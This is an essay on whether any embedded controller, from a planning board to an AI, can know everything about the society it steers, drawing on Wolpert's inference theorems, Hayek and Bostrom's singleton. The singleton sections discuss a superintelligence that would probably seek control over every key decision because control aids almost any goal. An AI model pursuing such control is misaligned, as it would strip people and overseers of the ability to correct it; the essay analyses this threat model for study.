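# Can a single controller ever know everything about the society it controls?

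## What it would mean to stand outside society

An Archimedean point is an imagined standpoint outside a system from which someone could see or move the whole of it. Philosophers, economists and social theorists have used the idea to argue about how far anyone can direct a society. A controller, meaning any person, state, planning board or AI that tries to direct a whole society, seems to need such a standpoint, because it would have to know everything about the society to steer all of it. But controllers are part of the societies they steer, so they would also have to know about their own plans and orders. Some writers conclude that total control of a society is impossible. Others reply that computers can now gather knowledge that no ministry could, or that control never required complete knowledge. The dispute predates modern AI, but it bears directly on the expectation, common among people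 who study advanced AI, that a single system might one day direct the world's affairs.

### From a lever to a point of view

The name comes from a boast about levers attributed to Archimedes. Plutarch, the first source quoted in NYU's *The Lever*, wrote some three centuries after Archimedes' death. He says Archimedes assured King Hiero of Syracuse that a given force could move any given weight, and that he could move this earth if he had another one to go to. Pappus of Alexandria, around AD 340, has the familiar wording, which NYU gives as "Give me a place to stand on, and I can move the earth." Both versions require a place off the earth, because neither the lever's fulcrum nor the person pushing the lever can rest on the earth itself. Mark Twain remarked in 1887 that the boast was safe, since Archimedes knew he would never have such a place to stand.

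In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* of 1641, René Descartes set aside every belief he could doubt and looked for a single certain one on which to rebuild the rest. He wrote that Archimedes had asked for just one firm and immovable point, and that he too could hope for great things if he found one unshakeable truth.

Twentieth-century philosophers extended the point to a view of the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how Thomas Nagel thought people arrive at such a view. They notice that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies, and that these things also act on other objects and would exist even if nobody perceived them. So they try to conceive of those things apart from any perspective. Nagel called the result the "view from nowhere", and Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception".

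Hilary Putnam denied that anyone could see the world from outside. Sankey explains in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that Putnam was attacking the belief that the world is a fixed totality of objects with exactly one true and complete description. Putnam thought that to state this belief, a philosopher has to look at the world and human thought together from a "God's Eye point of view", which nobody can do because nobody can step out of the human situation. Realists such as Michael Devitt answer that stones, trees and electrons exist independently of minds, a position that doesn't require one complete description of them. Similarly, a society may well be in a definite state at every moment even if nobody is in a position to know what that state is.

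Political philosophers have also used the Archimedean point as a metaphor for a position from which to judge society. According to *Rawls' New Methodology* (1990), John Rawls's theory of justice at first seemed to promise such a point in ethics, of the kind Kant and Sidgwick had sought. But a controller needs facts and some way of acting on them, rather than the fair standard that a judge of society needs.

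### Seeing from outside and moving from outside

Being able to move the earth, as Archimedes wanted, does not guarantee being able to see it whole, as Putnam's opponents wanted. Hannah Arendt described a case of this in *The Human Condition* (1958). She wrote that modern scientists remain earth-bound but set off processes on earth that belong to the wider universe. They can act from a universal standpoint but have lost the capacity to think from it, so they handle its laws "without true comprehension". The chapter's epigraph is a line of Kafka's about a man who found the Archimedean point and used it against himself.

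Arendt did not think this power over nature carried over to human affairs. She argued that people cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and that nobody can foretell what an act will lead to among equals who can all act in turn. She therefore called sovereignty "spurious" when a single isolated person or nation claims it. She thought mutual promises could create islands of predictability, but that they lose their binding force when people try to cover the whole future with them. The obstacle she describes is other people's capacity to start something new, which better instruments would not obviously remove.

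A controller can also predict and control society with a poor view of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an absolute conception of the world would be at best sufficient for prediction and control, and is not necessary for either. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) formally separates control from knowledge, defining an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. An agent that knows everything but can do nothing has a negligible effect, while one with decisive authority can have a large effect even if it understands little.

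Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. In a fast digital setting, the highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner than the ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries needed slow authorization, it finished only 2.8 times sooner. Luuk assumed that each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, so these numbers only illustrate the distinction and are not measurements of real governments.

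Leon Trotsky and Marshall McLuhan both made political use of Archimedes' idea of moving the world with a lever and a place to stand. Trotsky wrote in 1936 that the revolution had supplied a point of support but that the levers still had to be built. In 1964, McLuhan imagined Archimedes looking at the electric media and proposing to stand on people's eyes, ears and nerves. That place is inside society, where a controller may see less clearly but have more control.

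### What it means to be embedded

A controller is embedded when it is part of the system it observes or acts on, so it must also know its own states and actions. Physical distance does not determine whether a controller is embedded. An astronomer who watches the inhabitants of another planet through a telescope is not embedded in their society. She becomes embedded once she sends them orders and they answer, because her next order then helps cause what she is trying to forecast.

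AI theorists have met the problem in a mathematical form. AIXI is an idealised learning agent that no computer could run. It weighs every environment in a very broad class, those whose probabilities a program can approach from below with ever better estimates, and picks the actions with the best expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI itself lies outside that class, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes a world containing an agent like AIXI. This does no harm while agent and environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations, but real environments may contain other agents that reason in much the same way.

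*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a repaired version of AIXI with access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This puts the agent on the same level as the environments it considers, so the true world can be among its hypotheses. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, but the repair shows that being embedded in a world does not simply mean being ignorant of something about it, and that inferring ignorance from embeddedness requires a further argument.

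### Three meanings of "complete"

Much of the disagreement depends on what complete knowledge means. It could mean knowing every fact, being able to answer every question correctly, or knowing enough to defeat any response others might make. A small example shows how these differ.

Suppose drivers in a town can get home either over a bridge or by a longer ring road. The bridge jams if more than 600 cars use it between 5:00 and 5:15. The town's traffic controller runs the signals and has a sensor in every car, and she also drives home at five.

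Suppose a controller who is driving herself knows where every car is and where every other driver means to go. Exactly 600 of them are heading for a bridge that jams at 601 cars. She normally takes the bridge when she expects it to be clear and the ring road when she expects a jam. If she predicts that the bridge will be clear, she takes it and causes a jam. If she predicts a jam, she takes the ring road and the bridge stays clear. Either prediction turns out wrong even though she has every fact about the traffic, so another sensor would not help. She could decide to take the ring road whatever she predicts. She could then correctly predict that the bridge will stay clear, but she would no longer be acting on her forecast.

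The philosopher David Lewis gave a purer example of the same gap. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts. Neither god can work out from the facts he knows which of the two he is.

Suppose the controller has no sensors and wants only to keep the bridge from jamming. She sets the signal at its entrance to admit forty cars a minute, so at most 600 cars cross in fifteen minutes, whoever turns up and whatever they had planned. She knows almost nothing about the drivers, but she knows enough to meet that goal if people obey the light. She has no defence against a driver who runs it or a council that dismisses her. Whether a controller knows enough to win always depends on what she wants and what the others can do. If she wanted to decide where every resident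 goes each evening, the town would have far more ways to resist.

A controller has a *complete knowledge advantage* if it knows everything relevant to a society's course, including all that its members know and will do. It has a *decisive advantage* if it can get its way against all opposition, whether or not its knowledge is complete.

### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the case against total control looks like this:

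1. Every controller is embedded in the society it controls.
2. An embedded knower must miss something about the system it belongs to.
3. What it misses matters for control.
4. So total control of a society, the power to bring about whatever course for it the controller chooses, is impossible.

The argument is weakest between premises 2 and 3. The traffic controller missed the answer to one question on one evening, but her signal would still have kept the bridge clear. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the argument has to show that control depends on something an embedded knower misses, not just that the knower must miss something.

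Few people dispute premise 1, because a controller that sends orders into a society and receives reports from it is part of what happens there. Some social theorists make the stronger claim that an observer of society thinks in concepts that society supplied, and could not get outside it by moving further away.

The physicist David Wolpert defended premise 2 by proving that no predictor inside a world can answer every question about it. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended premises 2 and 3 together, arguing that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among its members and that no planner can gather it in one place. Those who believe that AI can centralise this knowledge reject Hayek's version of premise 2. They can accept Wolpert's proof, since a machine could hold everything the planners lacked and still fail to answer some question about itself.

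The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against premise 3 because he thinks a controller needs only enough of an advantage over everyone else. But according to a principle of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel. If that holds for societies, a controller much simpler than its society will lack responses it needs.

People's reactions to forecasts bear on both disputed premises. A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, and if this always made the prediction wrong, the forecaster couldn't predict the very outcomes she hoped to control. The remaining questions are empirical. How well statistical models predict lives and events gives some idea of how much a knower inside the society misses, and the record of central planners and surveillance states suggests how much the missing knowledge hurt them.

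### Why the argument matters for a single controller

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It need not manage daily life, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

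Control over major features is much less than total control, so a singleton could exist even if the four-step argument is sound. The power to prevent *any* threat is harder to reconcile with the argument, because an agency with that power would have to cope with plots and inventions it had not thought of. What the agency can find out also matters a great deal on Bostrom's account. He listed better surveillance and reliable lie detection among the technologies that would help a singleton to form, and said that wider use of cryptography could hinder some kinds of singleton.

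The question matters to people who expect a single AI to take control. *On visions of a good future for humanity* foresees a superintelligence able to take over every key decision about the course of civilisation and the fate of each human being. According to the essay, it would probably want to do so, because controlling one's environment helps with almost any goal. If a controller that is part of society must miss something that matters, people would keep some freedom of action even under such a machine, but anyone who relied on this argument would be badly unprepared if it failed.

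Doubters may see the argument as a reason to plan for a different future. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) finds the singleton hypothesis implicit, and often explicit, in discussions of how to align AI with human aims. The hypothesis rests partly on the assumption that an AI could rewrite itself and add hardware, with each gain making the next possible. Such self-improvement would make the AI more intelligent, but it would still be part of the society it was trying to know. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, objects to the idea of a separate machine mind. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he described superintelligence as something collective that has existed for thousands of years, and argued that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive.

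The argument also matters to anyone who would welcome a singleton. Bostrom thought a good one could end arms races and other problems that rival powers cannot solve among themselves. But he also recognised that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A world under a single agency has no neighbours, so nobody outside could correct the mistakes that agency made because it didn't know enough about its society. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself.

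## The argument that no predictor inside a world can answer every question about it

Karl Popper gave one of the best-known arguments that a predictor inside a world must miss something about it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The simplest defence of the second step is that anyone who could say today exactly what will be discovered tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper also gave a stronger defence, that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them, and that the same is true of a society of predictors who influence one another.

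Popper's argument leaves a good deal predictable. A forecaster can say that somebody will probably cure a disease within ten years without knowing the cure, and Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The argument also does little to rule out prediction by a controller that knows more than the people it controls. A machine that already knows how to make a cheap battery can predict what human engineers who are still looking for it will find. The argument rules out only the machine's predicting its own next discovery, and that limit matters only if the machine's plans depend on what it has yet to learn.

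### Telling someone what she will do

In a 1960 paper, the brain researcher Donald MacKay made a similar argument about a single person's choice. He supposed that her brain is fully deterministic and that somebody has predicted what she will do. As Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth explain in *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012), she can falsify the prediction if she believes it, because believing it changes the brain state on which the forecaster based it. The prediction is safe from being falsified this way only if she disbelieves it, but then she disbelieves something true. MacKay concluded that the prediction does not bind her and that the choice is still hers.

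Suppose a mayor deciding whether to run for another term will do the opposite of whatever she is told she will do, and will run if she is told nothing. A forecaster who knows this can't give her a true forecast, but he can be right every time if he keeps his forecasts to himself. So MacKay's argument limits what a forecaster can truthfully tell people about themselves, but it doesn't limit a controller that keeps its forecasts secret.

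In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) also rejected MacKay's claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of her learning it. He pointed out that engineers account for such effects. Adaptive controllers adjust to how a system responds to them, and engineers use Bellman's equations to choose an action now by working backwards from what will follow at each later stage. A forecaster can likewise work out how the mayor would react to each announcement. If she were less contrary, the forecaster might find an announcement that stays true after she hears it, as some published forecasts do.

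Mandayam Nayakar and colleagues raise a different objection, that MacKay treats unpredictability as if it were freedom. The controller may be unable to tell the mayor a reliable forecast of what she will do, yet still prevent her from running by keeping her name off the ballot.

### Putting Laplace's demon inside the universe

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. People now call it Laplace's demon. Laplace did not say where the demon was. Wolpert asked what happens if the demon is part of the universe it predicts, and he answered with proofs where Popper and MacKay had argued informally. (He dismissed some of Popper's statements about self-prediction as formally meaningless.)

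Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history u covers all of time and obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function, X, gives the state in which someone has prepared the device in each history, including the question it is meant to answer.
- The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's answer in each history, which is either yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

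The device may be a brain, a computer, or a scientist together with her instruments. The definition embeds the device in the universe by treating its questions and answers as facts about the universe's history, just like the weather.

The device has to determine the value of a third function on U, which Wolpert calls Γ, such as the state of the bridge at 5:15. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ equal γ?" In symbols, for every γ there must be some x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

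*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a minimal example with three histories. In the table below, Γ is the state of the bridge. In setup 1 the question is "Will the bridge be clear?", and in setup 2 it is "Will the bridge be jammed?" The last column is for a question about the device itself.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Bridge Γ | Correct reply to "Is your answer 'no'?" |
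|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear | no |
| b | 2 | no | clear | yes |
| c | 1 | no | jammed | yes |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c. The device correctly answers yes in a, where the bridge is clear, and no in c, where it is jammed. Setup 2 occurs only in b, where the device correctly predicts that there will be no jam. The device therefore infers the state of the bridge.

This standard is lenient. Under setup 2 the device always outputs no, which is correct only because no possible history combines that setup with a jam. Wolpert acknowledges that a device can meet the standard by accident. The leniency makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that cannot meet this standard could not meet a stricter one either.

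### The question every device gets wrong

According to the first demon theorem, for every device there is some function it cannot infer. The proof uses the question of whether the device's own answer will be "no". If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and vice versa. In every row of the table, the answer in the third column is wrong for the last column, and no other choice of answers would be correct.

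Wolpert shows how to turn a riddle about a forecaster into a question about the future of the physical world, so the forecaster can't avoid the problem by refusing to answer riddles about himself. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe gives its answer at eleven o'clock. The laws of physics determine which states the universe could be in at noon if the computer answers yes. Before eleven, we ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set of states at noon. The universe will be outside the set exactly if the computer answers no, so either answer would be wrong.

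More time or information does not help. Even if the programmer writes the correct answer into the program, the user may still draw the wrong conclusion from the output. Laplace could not solve the problem by building a second demon for the questions the first cannot answer and an overseer to choose between them, because the three together would count as one device with its own unanswerable question.

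Wolpert's theorem does not depend on chaos, quantum physics or any limit to computing power. It would hold in a finite, clockwork universe, and for a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. Better measurement extends forecasts limited by chaos, but it does not change Wolpert's limit. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the usual formula for chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially and the time over which a forecast stays useful depends on the logarithm of the measurement error. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast. Ganguly also argues that an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict, but only sketches a proof.

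The theorem matters most to a controller whose own forecasts change the outcome so that they turn out wrong. The traffic controller who drives home herself is in this position when her own car would cause the jam. If she predicts that the bridge will be clear, she drives onto it and jams it, and if she predicts a jam, she takes the ring road and the bridge stays clear. Such a controller can sometimes avoid the problem by committing to an action in advance, as she could by deciding to take the ring road whatever she predicts.

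### Two devices that watch each other

The second demon theorem says that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

In the proof, a forecaster called Bob is asked whether another, Alice, will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. Because the two forecasters are distinguishable, there must be a history in which they face these questions together.

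Wolpert illustrates this with a grid of coloured particles. The same pattern works for Bob and Alice, with one possible history in each cell:

| | Alice in setup 1 | Alice in setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in setup 1 | Bob yes, Alice yes | Bob no, Alice no |
| Bob in setup 2 | Bob yes, Alice no | Bob no, Alice yes |

Bob infers Alice. In the top row his answer always matches hers, so with setup 1 he correctly answers "Will Alice say yes?" In the bottom row his answer is always the opposite of hers, so with setup 2 he correctly answers "Will Alice say no?" To infer Bob, Alice would need one column in which their answers always match and another in which they always differ. But each of her columns has one match and one difference. A bigger grid would not help her, because every column would still cross both of Bob's rows.

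Bob's advantage comes only from how the two devices' answers line up across the possible histories. His device is no better than the other one, because each can give either answer in either setup, which makes them copies of each other by Wolpert's definition.

Among devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. The theorem therefore rules out two rivals who can each infer the other, but it allows a single dominant knower. Wolpert jokingly called this result, together with a related one about emulation, a "monotheism theorem". A device that another one infers is also worse off, because it must fail to infer at least three different yes-or-no functions, provided the two devices are distinguishable and their conclusion functions are not equivalent.

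Some of Wolpert's other results count against a dominant knower. He calls a device universal if it can infer every function under consideration and emulate every other device, which means reproducing the other device's answer for any setup that device might have. A physical device that was ever universal would need infinitely many possible setups and could be universal at only one moment, because the same machine a moment later counts as a copy of it. Even at that moment, it might be unable to infer all the other devices at once. It could answer a question about any one resident and still fail on a question about what all of them will do together, which a controller facing a crowd would want to know.

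Devices also do not always form a ranking. Three of them can form a circle in which each infers the next, as long as any two can be set up in every combination but all three cannot.

### Control as a kind of inference

Wolpert's limits on inference also apply to control, because his 2007 paper defines control so that any device that controls Γ also infers it. A device controls Γ if, for any question of the form "Does Γ equal γ?", it can make the answer yes or no, as its user chooses, and its conclusion correctly reports that answer. It follows that no device can control its own conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other.

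However, this definition requires the controller to know what it has done. Wolpert also defines a weaker notion, semi-control, in which a device can force Γ to take any value but its conclusion need not report that value. He thinks this falls short of what people ordinarily mean by control. The first demon theorem does not rule out semi-control, even when a device acts on itself. For example, a device that always outputs "yes" in one setup and always outputs "no" in another semi-controls its own output, although it still cannot correctly answer whether that output will be "no".

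Forcing the outcome is enough for many of a controller's purposes. The traffic controller who admits forty cars a minute keeps the bridge clear whether or not she predicts this. To get from premise 2 to premise 3, a defender of the argument would have to show that the controller needs a guaranteed correct report as well as the result. Wolpert's theorems don't show this. They do limit devices that try to control each other. If each of two devices can force the other into any setup, their setups are the same apart from their labels, so neither is independent of the other.

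### Counting the states an observer can tell apart

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true of classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop.

Suppose a controller's entire memory is ten on-off switches, and the rest of its society is a single coin lying heads or tails. The memory has 1,024 possible states, while the society, which includes the memory, has 2,048. Some states of the society must therefore share the same memory state, so the controller cannot tell them apart. Adding an eleventh switch would not help, because the switch would also be part of the society and would double the number of states of both.

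The controller can still find out about the coin by copying it onto one of the switches, but it cannot tell from the memory alone whether the copy is right. Breuer's theorem thus rules out complete knowledge of the whole society without making any particular fact about other people unknowable.

Wolpert's result about questions also rests on counting. Suppose a device keeps track of which question it is answering and has 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions. It would need 2,000 questions to ask about every combination of question and answer, so it cannot even pose every question about itself. Another device with at least 2,000 questions might be able to pose them all. The smaller device could not then pose every question about the larger one, so the larger device again has the advantage.

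Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, used an argument like the one about the answer "no" to reach a conclusion close to Breuer's. He treated an observation as an interaction that records a yes or a no in the observer's own state. A perfect observer must record the right answer whatever the state of the observed thing. Aerts showed that every observer has some definite properties that it cannot observe perfectly, so no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

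Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, used standard theorems about computation to show that a deterministic system able to run any program can contain a complete description of itself. The simplest case is a program that prints its own code. This is an exception to the idea that a system cannot contain a full account of itself, which is roughly what Hayek argued about a mind explaining its own workings. The description does not make the system omniscient, because no general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever stop. An AI with a perfect copy of its own program might therefore be unable to work out everything it will do.

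Someone can also know facts about the outside world without being able to work out what follows from them. Wolpert gives the example of a person who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. The product determines the two primes, but she may have no practical way to find them. Many formal theories of knowledge imply that she knows the primes anyway, because they assume that people know everything that follows from what they know, but Wolpert's extended theory of devices does not imply this. A controller with every record in the country could likewise have data that determine the answer to a question and still be unable to answer it.

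### How close to complete an embedded knower can come

Wolpert's theorems concern guaranteed correctness, which few controllers need. To measure how far a device falls short, Wolpert gives each history a probability and scores the device on each question, using its best setup for that question. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and the final score is the average over the questions. A device that is always right scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.

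The second demon theorem is much weaker when probabilities are taken into account. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other with scores arbitrarily close to 1. The pair of questions that makes them fail must still occur together in some history, but that history can be very unlikely. If each of the six rare histories in his construction has a probability of 1%, both devices score about 0.98.

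The limit returns when the two devices' setups are statistically independent. If each device also has two equally likely setups, the product of their scores cannot exceed one quarter. Both might score one half, or one might score 1 while the other does no better than guessing, as happens with Bob and Alice when all four cells of their table are equally likely. So if people choose their questions unpredictably, they and a controller cannot both predict each other well, but they cannot be sure that the controller will be the one that fails.

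Wolpert wrote that his limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", since people usually care about particular questions and not about every possible one. He also proved that for any single function there is some device that infers it. But the device in his proof works because its setup can pick out one particular history, so preparing the device also settles what the rest of the world is like. Allowing such devices strengthens his impossibility results but makes this possibility result weak. Only evidence can show how well real forecasters do on useful questions.

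### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on agents like AIXI, gives a more substantial positive result. Its *embedded Bayesian agents* treat themselves as part of their environment, so each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent predicts both what it will observe next and what it will do next, and it learns from both.

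Any predictor among other predictors seems to face a regress. Alice predicts Bob, who is predicting Alice, who is predicting Bob, and so on. If Alice had to work through this one step at a time, she would never finish. An embedded Bayesian agent can instead hold a single hypothesis about a universe in which both of them make predictions. Under the right condition, the agents' predictions converge on the true probabilities, and they predict themselves and one another consistently.

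The result is compatible with Wolpert's theorems because the agents give probabilities that become accurate only as they learn, while Wolpert's devices must give a guaranteed yes or no. The agents in the 2025 work, like the repaired version of AIXI, rely on reflective oracles, which can answer at random when either definite answer would turn out to be wrong. For example, a predictor might be asked whether its answer will be "no". A definite yes or no would be wrong, but a predictor that answers at random can correctly give the probability as one half.

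Being part of the world can even help these agents. If two of them are similar, perhaps as copies of the same AI model, each can treat its own behaviour as evidence about what the other will do. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. Each copy would do better by betraying the other, whatever the other did, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Since each copy expects the other to choose as it does, it has a reason to cooperate. A controller in a society full of its own copies could learn a lot about them by examining itself, though it would learn less about humans that way.

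All this requires a condition called *grain of truth*. The agent's hypotheses must include the true universe from the start, and the agent must give it a probability above zero. That universe includes the agent itself and everyone who is trying to predict it. The condition is hard to meet because a more sophisticated agent makes the universe more complicated, and the agent's hypotheses must still include that universe. The 2025 framework meets it with reflective oracles and a set of hypotheses that includes every universe a computer could simulate.

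No real controller has such an oracle. It would have to work with a much narrower set of hypotheses, and it could not be sure that any of them correctly described the society it is part of. If people came up with an invention or a form of resistance that none of its hypotheses allowed for, more data alone would not correct its predictions.

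## The argument that society's knowledge cannot be gathered in one place

Wolpert's theorems would hold even for a controller that had every fact about the other members of its society. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could collect those facts at all. In the socialist calculation debate, they disagreed over whether a state that owned every factory and mine could use them sensibly. The debate led Friedrich Hayek to argue that nobody can gather a society's knowledge in one place.

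### Pricing things that nobody sells

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which imagines a state that owns everything used in production and hands out consumer goods to its citizens. The citizens can still trade these goods with one another. If smokers regularly swap one cigar for five cigarettes, cigars have a price, and people may start using money to make trading easier. But nobody buys or sells blast furnaces, so they have no price.

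Without such prices, the state cannot compare costs. A new railway would make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. A company in a market economy can express both the savings and the costs in money. The state's planners would have only a list of tons and hours, and they cannot subtract tons of iron from hours of work. Mises thought they would still "issue an edict" for or against the railway, but would base it on vague estimates. He made an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changed, because planners there could keep repeating whatever the market had last settled on.

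Some socialists wanted to add everything up in hours of labour instead. Mises replied with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to produce, including one hour for each unit of raw material. The first takes eight hours of work and two units of the material, and the second takes nine hours and one unit. A planner counting only hours would treat the two goods as equal, although the first uses twice as much of the material, and would not notice if the material was running out.

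The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, but argued in 1936 that a state could find the right prices without private owners. Enrico Barone had already described the prices a socialist economy would need as the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations, but he thought solving them was impossible in practice. Lange proposed finding the solution by trial and error. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every machine and material, and managers would treat these prices as fixed and produce as cheaply as they could. The board would then raise the price of steel if factories ordered more than the mills supplied, and lower it if steel piled up.

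Lange's board needs little knowledge. It only has to find out whether there is too much or too little steel, not who wants it or why. In *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), which reprints his 1935 and 1940 essays on the debate, Hayek agreed that trial and error might work if conditions stayed roughly constant. But they change daily, and the board could act only after managers had reported a change and officials had checked the reports. He compared the scheme to an attacking army whose soldiers may move only on special command and only the exact distance that headquarters orders. The board would also have no regular surplus or shortage from which to correct prices in industries that work to order, such as shipbuilding, where yards rarely build the same ship twice in a short time.

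Lange returned to the subject nearly thirty years later, when planners in the Soviet Union, and soon afterwards in Chile, were looking to computers. He said that if he were writing his essay again, he would answer, "so what's the trouble?" A computer could solve the equations in less than a second, he argued, and the market was a computing device from before the electronic age. He still expected some economies to be too complex for any computer, and these would have to rely on the market.

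### Hayek's essay of 1945

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the difficulty lay in getting the numbers to put into the equations, whereas Lange's answer dealt with solving them. Hayek accepted that if somebody knew all the available resources and everyone's preferences, the best use of the resources would follow by logic. Economists call such facts "data", which means things given, but they seldom ask who the facts are given to. In a real society nobody has all of them. Each person has a few, which are often incomplete and sometimes contradict what other people believe.

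Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and a group of well-chosen experts might have the best of it. The other kind is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A foreman knows that a machine is standing idle this week. A shipper makes his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will soon be gone. Hayek thought this knowledge was as useful to society as knowing a better technique, although people tended to look down on those who profited from it.

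Hayek did not believe that knowledge of local circumstances could reach a central authority as statistics. To produce a total, a statistician has to group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot has the opposite problem, because he knows his own workshop but not what is happening elsewhere. Hayek used the market for tin to show how prices solve this problem. If a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the few people who know about it directly drive up the price by buying and selling. Manufacturers all over the world see the higher price and use less tin, whether or not they know the cause. Some switch to other materials, which then become more expensive too, so the users of those materials also economise.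 Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching a few dials.

Prices reflect how scarce goods are without collecting the underlying knowledge anywhere. The price of tin can rise by the same amount for many different reasons, so nobody can tell from the new price alone that a mine has closed. A controller that watched every price in the world would know how scarce things were but would still lack most of what the traders knew.

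The economist Israel Kirzner thought that readers often took too simple a lesson from the tin example. Prices can guide everyone correctly only if they already reflect what everyone knows, and how they come to do so is what needs explaining. Kirzner's *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984) explains this largely through wrong prices, which create chances to profit. If tin is cheaper in one port than in another by more than the cost of shipping it, someone who notices can profit by moving it, which brings the two prices closer together. The market may therefore contain a great deal of error at any moment, but it rewards people for finding it.

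According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), Hayek combined two claims. The first is that socially useful knowledge is dispersed, tied to particular situations and quick to change. The second is that prices, supported by competition and property rights, let people coordinate without anyone needing an overview of the whole society. The first claim matters more here because, if it is right, a controller cannot gather the knowledge even where markets use it badly.

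Discussions of Hayek often run together three claims about why a controller cannot gather this knowledge:

- People's knowledge is scattered among them and changes faster than they can report it.
- Some of it is tacit, so the people who use it cannot fully put it into words.
- Some of it does not exist until people act and compete.

A powerful enough computer would not be equally useful against all three.

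### Knowledge that is scattered and soon out of date

In his 1935 essay, Hayek estimated that the planners of a fairly advanced economy would have to solve for at least hundreds of thousands of unknowns. With the methods of the time they could not have finished in a lifetime, and they would have needed new answers continually. Computers have since removed much of this obstacle and weakened his objection to statistics. He pointed out that planners would have to treat two machines of the same model as different goods if one was more worn or stood in another town. That was hopeless for clerks with paper forms, but a database can keep a separate record for every machine, and sensors can update it without waiting for a manager's report.

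Hayek never said that gathering scattered knowledge was logically impossible. In 1945 he called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the solution that the market reaches. He went further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), where he said that the market produces less than people could if everything anyone knew were available in one place and could be entered into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge markets by that standard, because nobody knew how to meet it. Economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig now argue that AI may provide a way to meet it.

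A controller that collects records would still have to know what to look for. Kirzner pointed out that people can plan a search only for facts they know they lack. Someone may search for a colleague's telephone number without realising that the colleague is in the same room, or that she is the wrong person to call. Central planners are especially prone to this kind of ignorance because they cannot know where all the useful facts are or how much they do not know.

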